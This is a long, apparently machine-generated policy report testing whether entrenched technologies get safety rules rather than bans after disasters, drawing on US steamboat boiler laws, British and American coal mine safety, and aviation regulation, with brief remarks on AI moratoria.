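# Why disasters involving entrenched technologies yield safety rules rather than bans

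## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Governments have responded very differently to deadly accidents in industry and transport, and the death toll does not determine the response. On 14 October 1913 a methane explosion at the Universal colliery in Senghenydd, south Wales, killed 439 people, and a rescuer died in the following days. It remains Britain's worst mining disaster, according to the BBC's *1913 Senghenydd mine disaster*. Mining disasters elsewhere have killed more people. *This Day in History* lists 1,099 dead at Courrières in France in 1906 and 1,549 at Benxihu in China in 1942. None of these explosions ended coal mining. World coal output in 2025 was 9.1 billion tonnes, close to the record, according to the International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). Germany, by contrast, gave up nuclear power after an accident in Japan that injured nobody in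 Germany. Until March 2011 it got a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors, according to *Nuclear Power in Germany*, a country profile by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. That month an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant. Germany shut eight of its reactors at once and the last three on 15 April 2023, according to DW's *Germany shuts down its last nuclear power stations*.

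One common explanation for such differences is that a society will not give up a technology it depends on. Testing this explanation requires agreeing on what it means to depend on a technology, how a government can respond to a disaster, and which disasters count.

### What makes a technology entrenched

An entrenched technology is one that many people, firms or public services rely on and could not give up quickly without large losses. The idea owes much to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who wrote mainly in the 1980s. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* summarises his argument that a society can still steer a young technology but does not yet know what harm it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision the "control cost".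 He listed signs that it would be high: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

Those signs describe how hard a technology is to change, but not how many people depend on it. Collingridge applied them to the US space shuttle, among other cases. The shuttle was extremely inflexible, yet no town relied on it for light or heat. Cars are nearly the reverse, since each one is small and cheap compared with a power station, but whole regions cannot function without them. A useful measure therefore has to cover both how much people depend on a technology and how hard it is to give up.

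Dependence on a technology can be measured by its share of national supply and by the number of people who work with it or use it. Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019) puts coal's share of Britain's energy at more than 95 percent in 1900 and still around 90 percent in 1950. Employment in coal peaked in 1920 at 1.19 million, more than one worker in twenty. Output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, the year of the Senghenydd disaster. Germany's reactors supplied a quarter of the country's electricity in 2011, and electricity is only part of the energy a country uses. On these measures British coal was much more entrenched. The number of users is worth counting separately, because a technology can account for a small part of national output even when hospitals or households cannot replace it.

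How hard it is to abandon a technology depends on the capital already invested in it and on the substitute, meaning another way to get the same benefit at a bearable cost. In *Assessing carbon lock-in*, Erickson et al. (2015) measured this difficulty for equipment that burns fossil fuel. They took the lifetime of each kind of equipment and estimated how high a carbon dioxide tax would have to be before an owner would scrap a working unit and buy a cleaner one. The tax was about $30 a tonne for coal power plants, which last 45 years on average, and over $1,000 a tonne for petrol and diesel cars, although cars wear out much sooner. They also used market share as a rough proxy for political and institutional support, reasoning that the institutions around a technology grow with it, and suggested the number of voting-age workers as a possible indicator of political weight. The dollar figures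 depend on energy scenarios and costs from the mid-2010s, and clean alternatives have become cheaper since, so the method is more applicable today than the figures.

The time needed to build a substitute matters as well as its price. One that seems affordable but takes fifteen years to build is little help to a minister in the week after an explosion.

Entrenchment also changes over time, so a claim that a technology is entrenched needs a date. Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. By then heating, cooking and railways had largely moved to other energy sources, and natural gas, with some help from nuclear and renewables, had replaced coal in its remaining uses. Our World in Data counts 699 people employed in coal in Britain in 2019. A mining disaster in 2013 would have involved a much less entrenched technology than one in 1913.

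### The scale of responses

After a disaster, a government's response can range from doing nothing to permanently banning the technology. Seven steps cover this range, ordered roughly by how much use of the technology each one stops and for how long.

The lowest level of response is no change. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), school shootings in the United States seize public attention but seldom lead to new policy, because the issue is contested and each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The next level is voluntary measures, which an industry adopts without legal compulsion. In 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the main trade association of the American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety commitments for its members. A safety rule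 is a binding requirement on how people design, test or operate a technology, and it lets use continue. The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989 led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to oil spills, while tankers continued to carry oil.

The other four steps all stop something, and this report calls any of them a "halt". A grounding temporarily stops one model, site or operator until someone fixes a named fault. In March 2019 aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had crashed twice in five months, and it returned to passenger service at the end of 2020 after Boeing had changed its flight-control software. A moratorium is also temporary but covers a whole class of activity, with or without stated conditions for lifting it. Three days after the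 Fukushima disaster, according to Power Technology, the German chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month suspension of a plan to run the country's reactors for longer. A phase-out removes the technology over a set period. Germany scheduled all its reactors to close by the end of 2022, and when Russian gas ran short it moved the date to April 2023. A ban is a permanent prohibition. In 1988 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts, a garden game with weighted metal spikes that had killed children.

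The German example appears twice because one disaster can produce several responses in turn. Germany's three-month suspension became a phase-out within the year, and a grounding often ends with a new safety rule. For comparing cases, the response that matters is the one a government settled on, usually some years after the event. The scale records only what a government did about the use of a technology, not whether people became safer. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law does not prove a government has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

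### New units and the installed base

The installed base is the stock of units or services already in use, such as running reactors or cars on the road. A government can forbid new ones and leave the existing ones alone, or it can remove the existing ones too. People often call both "stopping" a technology, but they cost different amounts, and different people bear the costs.

The reason is that money already spent cannot be recovered. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a new coal plant would produce electricity for $65 per megawatt-hour, including $30 for fuel and other running costs, while a new wind farm would produce it for $60. Before the coal plant is built, choosing wind saves $5 per megawatt-hour. Once it is built, the choice is between spending $30 to keep it running and $60 to replace it, so closing it early costs an extra $30 per megawatt-hour. If the plant emits about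 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a carbon tax of about $33 a tonne would be needed to make closure worthwhile, which is roughly the average that Erickson et al. calculated for coal.

The size of the owner's loss depends on the plant's age. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) divides a plant's life into a period when the owner is paying for it, a period when earnings repay the outlay, and a period of profit. Closing a plant before it has repaid the outlay leaves what the paper calls stranded investment, while closing it later strands only expected profits. According to OSW, a Warsaw research institute, Germany's first phase-out law, in 2002, let each reactor run until it had produced a set quota of energy, with the last closure due around the start of the 2020s. An arrangement like that gives owners time to earn, unlike shutting eight reactors at once.

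Removing the installed base harms others besides its owners. Workers lose jobs, users have to find a substitute quickly, and much of the surrounding property loses its purpose. Seto and colleagues give the example of pipelines, refineries and petrol stations, whose value depends on the fuel that passes through them. Their owners have strong reasons to defend that fuel even though they burn none of it themselves. A stop on new units hurts different people, mainly builders, manufacturers, and those waiting for a benefit that others already have. It hurts countries that are still building the most.

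A permanent stop on new units is in effect a phase-out that lasts until the existing units wear out, so how much the two decisions differ depends on how fast that happens. People replace mobile phones and computers long before they have to, so a stop on new ones would shrink the stock within a few years. The same stop on coal plants would leave many running for decades.

Artificial intelligence has a similar division. Frontier AI development is the training of new models more capable than any existing one. It is separate from the use of models already released, which businesses and public services may have come to rely on. They could keep using those models during a moratorium on frontier development.

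### Focusing events and the claim to be tested

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or symbol that draws officials' attention to a problem they had been ignoring. Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose definition in 1997, and most researchers on disaster policy use his version. In the wording that DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare; it does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm; the harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community; and policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

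Because the definition includes possible future harm, an accident in Japan can count as a focusing event in Germany. But the definition also requires suddenness, which excludes harm that builds up slowly. Per unit of energy, coal kills more people through local air pollution than any other source, according to Our World in Data, but officials learn of those deaths through statistics that accumulate over years. Coal smoke therefore doesn't meet the definition, though a mine explosion does. DeLeo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about COVID-19, which dominated the agenda of the US Congress but was neither sudden nor confined to one place.

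Birkland put the word "potential" in his definition because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have much effect. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed which issues dominated discussion in their field, and that organised groups often tried to widen or contain the issue afterwards. But many disasters never set off the mobilisation that would link a change in discussion to a change in law. Later research, which DeLeo and colleagues review, suggests that single events tend not to lead to new policy, and that a series of similar events has more effect.

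In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Catastrophe and Control*, Roush (1994) studied five failures in "well-entrenched technological systems": the New York blackouts of 1965 and 1977, the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the Bhopal leak. He found that citizens used what the disasters revealed to press for safety improvements and more say over such systems. This fits the expectation that entrenched technologies get rules. But his cases were among the most heavily publicised of their time, so they cannot show how often disasters lead to such pressure, and he also described the American nuclear industry as in slow decline after Three Mile Island.

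This report tests the claim that the more entrenched a technology is when disaster strikes, the more likely the response is to be safety rules rather than a halt. Theories of policy change offer rival explanations, in which the response depends mostly on public fear or the strength of organised opposition. Entrenchment has to be measured as it stood before the disaster, because inferring it from a technology's survival would assume the answer. The measures are the technology's share of output or energy, the jobs, users and capital tied to it, and the cost and delay of a substitute as people understood them at the time. A technology that scored high on most of these measures and was halted anyway would count against the claim, as would a series of barely entrenched technologies that faced nothing stricter than new rules after their disasters.

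## Steam boilers and coal mines, from 1838

Steamboat explosions led the United States to pass its first safety law. Commercial steamboats began running on the Hudson in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion followed in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Over the next three decades, 185 boats blew up on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, and 45 elsewhere in the country. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852.

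The standard study of these laws is John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). Burke argued that public anger over the deaths, together with pressure from scientists and engineers, wore down the belief that an owner's self-interest was enough to protect passengers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), a draft paper by the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, disputed one part of his account. They collected new figures for explosions, deaths and traffic, and concluded that steamboats had been getting safer per mile travelled well before any federal law.

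### Why boilers burst, and what Congress considered

A typical western steamboat carried a row of cylindrical wrought-iron boilers, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. The main drive shaft powered the pump that fed them water, so the pump stopped whenever the boat stopped at a landing. The crew kept the fires burning to keep up steam. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Langlois and colleagues report that most explosions happened at or near docks for this reason. Steamboat men knew that low water and explosions went together but could not explain why. One popular theory was that overheated water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded.

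In 1824 the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill in the House of Representatives then called for an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers like the Aetna's, but it failed soon after leaving committee. This was the closest any proposal in the steamboat record came to a ban, and it concerned only one type of boiler. Boats in the east mostly used low-pressure boilers, so a substitute existed, but western boats depended on the high-pressure type, which was cheap to build where fuel was plentiful and skilled labour scarce. It was also unclear whether a ban would have saved lives, because before 1832 low-pressure boiler explosions had injured more people than high-pressure ones.

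Giving up steamboats would have sent travellers back to stagecoaches, which Langlois and colleagues think were considerably more dangerous. They also estimate that the distance travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers grew from about 50 million miles in 1825 to nearly 600 million in 1838.

Congress paid for research before it regulated. In February 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people. The Treasury then gave the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, the first federal grant for private research, to find out why boilers failed. The investigators built a small glass boiler so they could watch the water inside, and they blew up others in a quarry. They disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. In 1836 they recommended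 inspection, minimum standards and penalties. Congress took two more years to act. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the two Acts, lists the obstacles: owners' opposition, disagreement about causes, and doubt that the federal government had the power to interfere with private property.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

On 25 April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded just above Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues count 151 dead, but estimates in *Invention & Technology* of more than 300 aboard and 117 survivors imply more than 180. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill, and the disaster moved the House to act. Ten weeks later Congress enacted a law "to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers" on steam vessels.

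The 1838 Act required owners to have boilers inspected every six months. A federal district judge appointed the inspectors, but the owner applied for each inspection and paid the five-dollar fee, which was the inspector's only income from the work. The Act prescribed no test, and the inspector gave only an opinion on whether the boiler was sound and fit for use. Owners had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", but nobody examined or licensed them. The Act relied mainly on punishment after the event. Crew whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and in a lawsuit the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Langlois and colleagues found that few people ever sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

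Fourteen years later Congress replaced most of this system for passenger boats. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the new law. That death toll probably includes other kinds of steamboat disaster, because the figures in Langlois and colleagues work out to only 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852.

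The Act that the U.S. Congress passed on 30 August 1852 addressed each weakness of the first:

- **Inspection.** The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw local boards in the main ports. The government now paid the inspectors. A passenger boat without a certificate could not obtain its licence to operate, so an inspector could in effect ground it.
- **Pressure tests.** Every year inspectors filled each boiler with water and pumped up the pressure to one and a half times the level at which a high-pressure boiler would work. A boiler meant to run at 80 pounds per square inch had to withstand 120. No new high-pressure boiler could run above 110.
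- **Licensed engineers.** Inspectors examined engineers and pilots and licensed them for a year at a time. They could revoke a licence for negligence, and anyone who hired an unlicensed engineer forfeited $100.

The Act also addressed the danger at the landings by requiring boilers to have an ample supply of water "whether such vessel is in motion or not". Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach so that nobody could hold it shut to gain speed.

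Langlois and colleagues found that eastern owners tended to oppose the legislation, while western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections and pressed for the licensing of engineers. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the clause that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The Act exempted ferries, tugs and small canal steamers.

### What the boiler laws achieved

Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates of explosions and deaths per mile, along with estimates of traffic. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives the number of explosions and deaths in each year. The table groups the years by the law in force and starts after 1830, an exceptionally deadly year.

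| Years | Federal law in force | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | None until October 1838 | 8 | 92 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 1838 Act | 11 | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 1852 Act | 6 | 72 | 28 |

The death rate fell by more than half after the 1838 Act, but it had already been falling. When Langlois and colleagues tested for an effect of the Act apart from this trend, they found none. The number of deaths still rose because traffic grew so fast. Explosions killed especially many people from 1847 to 1852, about 176 a year, partly because boats had become larger and more crowded. Passengers who thought the danger was growing were right about the number of deaths, though an explosion had become less likely on any given mile.

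The 1852 Act did have a measurable effect. Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend that, without the law, there would have been about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the actual 47. Some of the difference may be due to better equipment. Just before 1852, boat owners widely adopted the "doctor pump", which fed the boilers even when the boat was standing still, and glass water gauges became practical at about the same time. Explosions per mile were 77 percent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860, which suggests that the Act mostly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

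Enforcement was uneven. After a burst flue killed seven people on the New World, a writer in Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* doubted that inspectors in his district were strictly applying the rules on lifeboats and life preservers. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers resisted a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced under the Act.

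Boiler rules also did little to prevent other steamboat deaths. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* gives an inspector's figures for most of that year, when explosions killed 125 people and collisions killed 308. Nearly all the collision deaths occurred when the Lady Elgin sank on Lake Michigan. The magazine blamed sailing vessels that carried no lights and asked Congress for another law.

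### British mines and the second shaft

Britain also began with an inspector who could do little about accidents. An Act of 1842 barred women and girls from working underground and restricted the employment of boys. The government appointed one inspector the following year, but he had no power to examine mine safety until the Coal Mines Inspection Act of 1850, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Mines Inspectorate and predecessors*. That Act raised the number of inspectors to four. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, records six inspectors in 1852 and twelve in 1860. An Act of 1855 added general safety rules for all collieries.

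None of these rules required a mine to have more than one way out. Hartley colliery in Northumberland had a single shaft for the men, the coal, the air and the pump that kept the workings dry. On the morning of 16 January 1862 the pumping engine's cast-iron beam snapped, and half of it fell down the shaft. Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industrial history, puts the weight of that half at more than 20 tons. It struck a cage carrying eight men to the surface and brought down enough timber and debris to block the shaft. Rescuers needed several days to reach the two shifts underground, and by then foul air had killed them all. The disaster killed 204 men and children, according to the National Coal Mining Museum's *Voices in the Coalshed* (2022).

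According to a Commons question recorded in Hansard for 13 February, the inquest jury recommended that engine beams be made of malleable iron, which bends before it breaks, and that every working colliery have a second shaft. Malleable iron would have made the accident less likely, and a second shaft would have let the men escape no matter what had blocked the first.

Parliament adopted the second recommendation. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons that the coming bill would provide for a second shaft where practicable more than it would interfere with the general working of mines (Hansard, 12 June 1862). The bill became law on 7 August, less than seven months after the disaster. New mines had to have two shafts from the start, while existing mines had to secure access to a second. The Lords added a clause protecting mine owners whose existing contracts would have prevented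 them from digging one. Lord Ravensworth said that coal owners had not opposed the measure (Hansard, 24 July 1862).

Inspectors could check the rule easily, because they could see whether a mine had a second exit without judging anyone's competence or guessing at the cause of the next accident. But the rule was narrow, and could largely remove one danger while leaving the most feared one, explosions, in place. The colliery at Senghenydd had two shafts when it exploded in 1913, yet a second exit is little use to men killed by blast or poisonous gas before they reach it. Accidental deaths below ground did fall, from 2.75 for every 1,000 British coal miners in 1871 to 1.34 in 1900, after Parliament had added many further rules and mine owners had changed their methods.

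### American coal mines from Monongah to Upper Big Branch

In the United States the states regulated coal mines, and Congress took more than sixty years to give federal inspectors strong powers over them. On 6 December 1907 an explosion tore through two connected mines at Monongah, West Virginia, and killed 362 men and boys by the official count. Coal dust spread the blast through the workings, but investigators never agreed on what had ignited it. Coal then supplied roughly three quarters of the country's energy. In May 1910 Congress created a Bureau of Mines to study explosions, rescue methods and safer equipment, but the founding Act expressly denied the bureau's staff any right to inspect or supervise mines. Congress had also paid for research on steamboats before regulating them.

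Federal inspectors gained the right to enter mines in 1941, but they had no safety code to enforce and could only report what they found. In March 1947 an explosion at Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 miners after inspectors had repeatedly warned about coal dust there. A methane explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine, also in Illinois, killed 119 in December 1951. Seven months later the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 let inspectors order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. But the Act exempted mines with fewer than 15 workers until 1966, and an operator who broke a safety standard faced no fine unless he also defied an order.

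The next major law followed the explosion at Consolidation Coal's No. 9 mine near Farmington, West Virginia, on 20 November 1968, which killed 78 men. Fires forced the company to seal the mine with the dead inside. Investigators did not establish what had ignited the methane, though a federal inspector's 1970 memo reported that someone had disabled the alarm on a ventilation fan. Coal was generating about half of American electricity at the time. In February 1969 tens of thousands of West Virginia miners went on strike, but they were demanding compensation for black lung, the disease that coal dust causes. President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on 30 December 1969. It required four full inspections of every underground mine each year, made fines mandatory for violations, limited dust in the air and provided payments for miners disabled by black lung. In 1977 Congress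 moved enforcement to a new Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) in the Department of Labor.

At the Sago mine in West Virginia, on 2 January 2006, methane exploded in an abandoned section that the operator had sealed off. Federal investigators concluded that lightning was the most likely cause. The blast broke through the seals, which met a federal standard that was far too weak for an explosion of that force. One miner died in the explosion, and eleven others died of carbon monoxide poisoning while they waited for rescue. The MINER Act became law on 15 June 2006. It required mines to store breathable air underground, install wireless communication and tracking, and prepare emergency plans, and it ordered a stronger standard for seals. Like the second shaft at Hartley, most of these measures were meant to keep miners alive after an accident.

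Sago also led to the closest thing to a moratorium in this history. When two more miners died on 1 February 2006, Governor Joe Manchin of West Virginia asked every coal mine in the state to stop production until it had carried out safety checks. The mines complied and quickly resumed work. Manchin didn't propose ending coal mining, and none of the federal laws described here banned it.

The explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, also in West Virginia, killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. Investigators found that a cutting machine with worn bits had ignited methane, that the flame was not put out because water sprays were missing, and that coal dust the company had left in the tunnels had carried the explosion through miles of workings. Existing rules covered each of these faults, but making the company obey them was difficult. Massey had contested many of its penalties, and MSHA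 had not effectively used its power, held since 1977, to crack down on mines with a pattern of serious violations.

A bill to toughen penalties and strengthen the agency won a House majority in December 2010, 214 votes to 193, but failed because its sponsors used a procedure that required two thirds. Congress passed no new mine safety statute in response to the disaster, though it used a financial reform bill already under consideration to require publicly traded companies to disclose their safety violations. MSHA tightened its rules on coal dust that autumn, and in 2013 it made the pattern-of-violations power easier to use. Coal still generated about 45 percent of American electricity in 2010, which helps explain why nobody in Congress was trying to shut the industry down. It doesn't explain why Congress passed a mine safety law after Sago but not after a disaster that killed more than twice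 as many people.

### Fewer deaths and fewer miners

MSHA publishes yearly counts of coal miners and deaths since 1900. The figures below are rounded, and the rates are calculated from them.

| Year | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 680,000 | 3,242 | 4.8 |
| 1950 | 483,000 | 643 | 1.3 |
| 1968 | 134,000 | 311 | 2.3 |
| 1980 | 253,000 | 133 | 0.5 |
| 2010 | 135,000 | 48 | 0.4 |

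Most of the decline in deaths came before federal inspectors could order anyone out of a mine. Between 1907 and 1950, the number of miners fell by less than a third, while the death rate fell by nearly three quarters. State laws, union pressure, and the Bureau of Mines' work on safer explosives and on spreading crushed rock over coal dust may all have contributed, but the yearly totals are not enough to separate their effects.

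The period from 1950 to 1968 is the clearest example of why the number of deaths is a poor measure of a law's success, in this case the 1952 Act. Deaths fell by half, but machines and lost customers cut the workforce by nearly three quarters, so the risk to each remaining miner rose. Farmington accounts for part of the rise, but the 1968 rate would still have been about 1.7 without it. Miners also worked more days a year in the 1960s than in 1950, so some of the increase reflects longer exposure. Output was around 560 million short tons in both years. Mechanisation halved deaths per ton because far fewer people went underground to dig the coal.

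Between the 1969 Act and 1980, the workforce nearly doubled while deaths fell by more than half. Falling employment can't explain the drop in deaths, so it is the best evidence that federal enforcement saved lives. Part of the drop, though, came from the shift to surface mining, which is safer and overtook underground mining during the 1970s.

### Enforcement in 2026

The 1977 law, as amended by the MINER Act, remains the basis of federal mine safety enforcement. Inspectors must still examine every underground mine in full four times a year. The coal industry is smaller than it was in 2010, and coal generated roughly a sixth of the country's electricity in 2025. Around ten coal miners a year died in accidents between 2021 and 2024.

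The main recent disputes have been about how far the agency should use its powers. In 2024 MSHA halved the permitted exposure to silica dust, which scars the lungs and which miners breathe in when they cut through rock to reach thin seams. Coal operators were due to comply by April 2025, but the agency postponed enforcement that month, and a federal appeals court put the rule on hold while it heard an industry challenge. In July 2025 MSHA also proposed to end its district managers' power to require extra precautions before approving a mine's plans for ventilation and roof support.

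## Aircraft and airships, from 1926

The United States regulated flying at a much earlier stage than it had regulated steamboats or coal mines. Airlines wanted regulation because they doubted the public would buy tickets until the government vouched for the aircraft. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules, and "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents". That last duty became the main source of new safety rules, and it allowed airliners to keep flying after crashes that killed hundreds of people.

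### From a wreck to an order

In the United States, a new model of airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. Some proposals for licensing AI models copy this step. When an airliner crashes, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), leads the investigation. Its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), describes its task in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* as establishing "the facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of each accident. The NTSB neither writes flight rules nor directs air traffic, so it can blame the FAA, which does both. Its investigators collect the wreckage, flight recordings and maintenance records, and may question witnesses in public. The board then votes on a probable cause and a list of recommendations. Nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

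The recommendations are not binding, and the FAA must reply to them but may refuse. If it agrees that a design has a dangerous fault, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that names the affected models, the inspection or repair they need and a deadline. An aircraft that misses the deadline may not fly. Most directives leave the fleet in service while mechanics do the work. When the danger is urgent, the FAA can require the repair before the next flight, which amounts to a grounding.

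Identifying the cause of a crash limits how much flying has to stop. If investigators trace it to a cargo door, nobody has to doubt the wings, or other models with different doors. But the process depends on the regulator acting on their findings. In 1972 a badly latched cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and to the cabin floor above it, but the FAA let the manufacturer handle the problem through voluntary service bulletins instead of issuing a directive. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA then made the changes compulsory.

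### The Cutting crash and the 1938 Act

The separation between investigator and regulator grew out of a crash that the regulator itself investigated. On 6 May 1935 a Transcontinental & Western Air DC-2, low on fuel, hit the ground in fog while trying to reach an emergency landing field in Missouri. Five of the 13 people on board died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, part of the Commerce Department, put much of the blame on a poor weather forecast and on the airline, which had let the aircraft leave Albuquerque with a faulty radio. But the Bureau also ran the radio beacons that guided airliners. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland of New York held its own inquiry and blamed the Bureau, criticising its navigation aids and management.

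The Civil Aeronautics Act became law in June 1938, three years after the crash. It moved regulation out of the Commerce Department and created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents independently. The crash was only one reason for the Act. More airliners had crashed in the winter of 1936–37, and the airlines wanted protection from competition, which the Act gave them by requiring a government certificate for each route. The Air Safety Board lasted only until 1940, when President Roosevelt passed its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. Congress later separated accident investigation from rule-writing again, and the NTSB has been fully independent since 1975.

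Nobody in Congress tried to ban airliners, although the country could easily have done without them. American airlines carried fewer than a million passengers in 1935, while the railways carried more than 400 million. By the measures set out at the start, air travel was barely entrenched, yet the government responded with rules. This counts against the claim that entrenchment produces rules. One explanation is that the government had other reasons to keep airlines in business. It paid them to carry mail, and it regarded aircraft factories as a military asset.

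### Grand Canyon and the 1958 Act

Two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart on 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation bound for Kansas City and a United DC-7 bound for Chicago. They collided at about 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. No earlier airline accident had killed as many. Controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, and the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that they had not seen each other in time. It could not establish why, but suggested clouds, the restricted view from the cockpits and the limits of human eyesight as possible reasons. It also noted that the air traffic service lacked the equipment and staff to warn them.

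The remedy was radar, more controllers and a single authority over airspace. Congress voted money for equipment in 1957, but the new authority took longer because the military controlled its own flights and claimed airspace of its own. In April 1958 an Air Force fighter hit a United DC-7 near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. In May a military jet trainer hit a Capital Airlines Viscount over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the next day, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. The Act created the Federal Aviation Agency (renamed the Federal Aviation Administration by Congress in the 1960s). It gave the agency control of airspace for civil and military aircraft.

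It took a series of collisions to produce the law, which is consistent with the research that DeLeo and colleagues review. By then airlines were carrying more than 40 million passengers a year, and they kept flying throughout.

### Two groundings

A grounding can end safely only when someone knows what to fix, as Britain learned with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. On 10 January 1954 a Comet belonging to the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC withdrew its Comets at once. Most of the wreckage was still on the seabed, so engineers had to guess at the cause. They thought an engine fire was most likely, made dozens of changes and returned the aircraft to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The British government then withdrew the model's certificate.

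The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government laboratory, put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the changes in cabin pressure on each flight. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would split the metal without blowing the fuselage apart. The cabin failed after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including 1,221 real flights before the test. The two lost aircraft had made 1,290 and 900 flights. Repeated pressure had started cracks at the corners of openings in the cabin wall, where the stress was much higher than the designers had believed. De Havilland's test section had survived more than 15,000 cycles, but the company had first loaded it to twice the normal pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue.

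In February 1955, a public inquiry under Lord Cohen accepted metal fatigue as the cause of the crashes. De Havilland redesigned the Comet with thicker skin and rounded windows, and the Comet 4 entered service on 4 October 1958, four and a half years after the second crash. The original Comet 1 never carried airline passengers again. The long grounding caused the public little disruption because only a few airlines had owned Comets, and they went back to propeller aircraft. But de Havilland lost its lead, since Boeing's 707 also began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958.

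The DC-10 had many more users when one lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago on 25 May 1979. All 271 people on board American Airlines Flight 191 died, along with two on the ground. The engine tore away hydraulic lines, and the slats on that side retracted. Slats are panels that extend from the front of the wing to give lift at low speed. Losing the engine also cut power to the captain's stall warning. The pilots climbed at the speed their procedures called for, which was too slow for the damaged wing.

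Investigators traced the separation to a maintenance shortcut. American's mechanics had been using a forklift to remove the engine together with the pylon that attaches it to the wing, which saved about 200 hours of work per aircraft but could crack the pylon's rear mounting. The FAA ordered inspections within days and, when more cracks came to light, suspended the model's certificate on 6 June, grounding 138 US aircraft. The agency lifted the suspension 37 days later, on 13 July, after requiring inspections and forbidding the shortcut. The NTSB did not publish its final report until December. The DC-10 could return sooner than the Comet because inspectors could find the crack and mechanics could repair it, while the Comet needed a new fuselage. The 737 MAX grounding that began in 2019 lasted 20 months in the United States, longer than the DC-10's but shorter than the Comet's.

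Each grounding covered only one model. By 1979 American airlines carried more than 300 million passengers a year, but other wide-body jets could take over some of the DC-10's flights, which helps explain why the regulator could ground a model so quickly. A fault common to all jets would have been much harder to act on.

### The Hindenburg and the end of passenger airships

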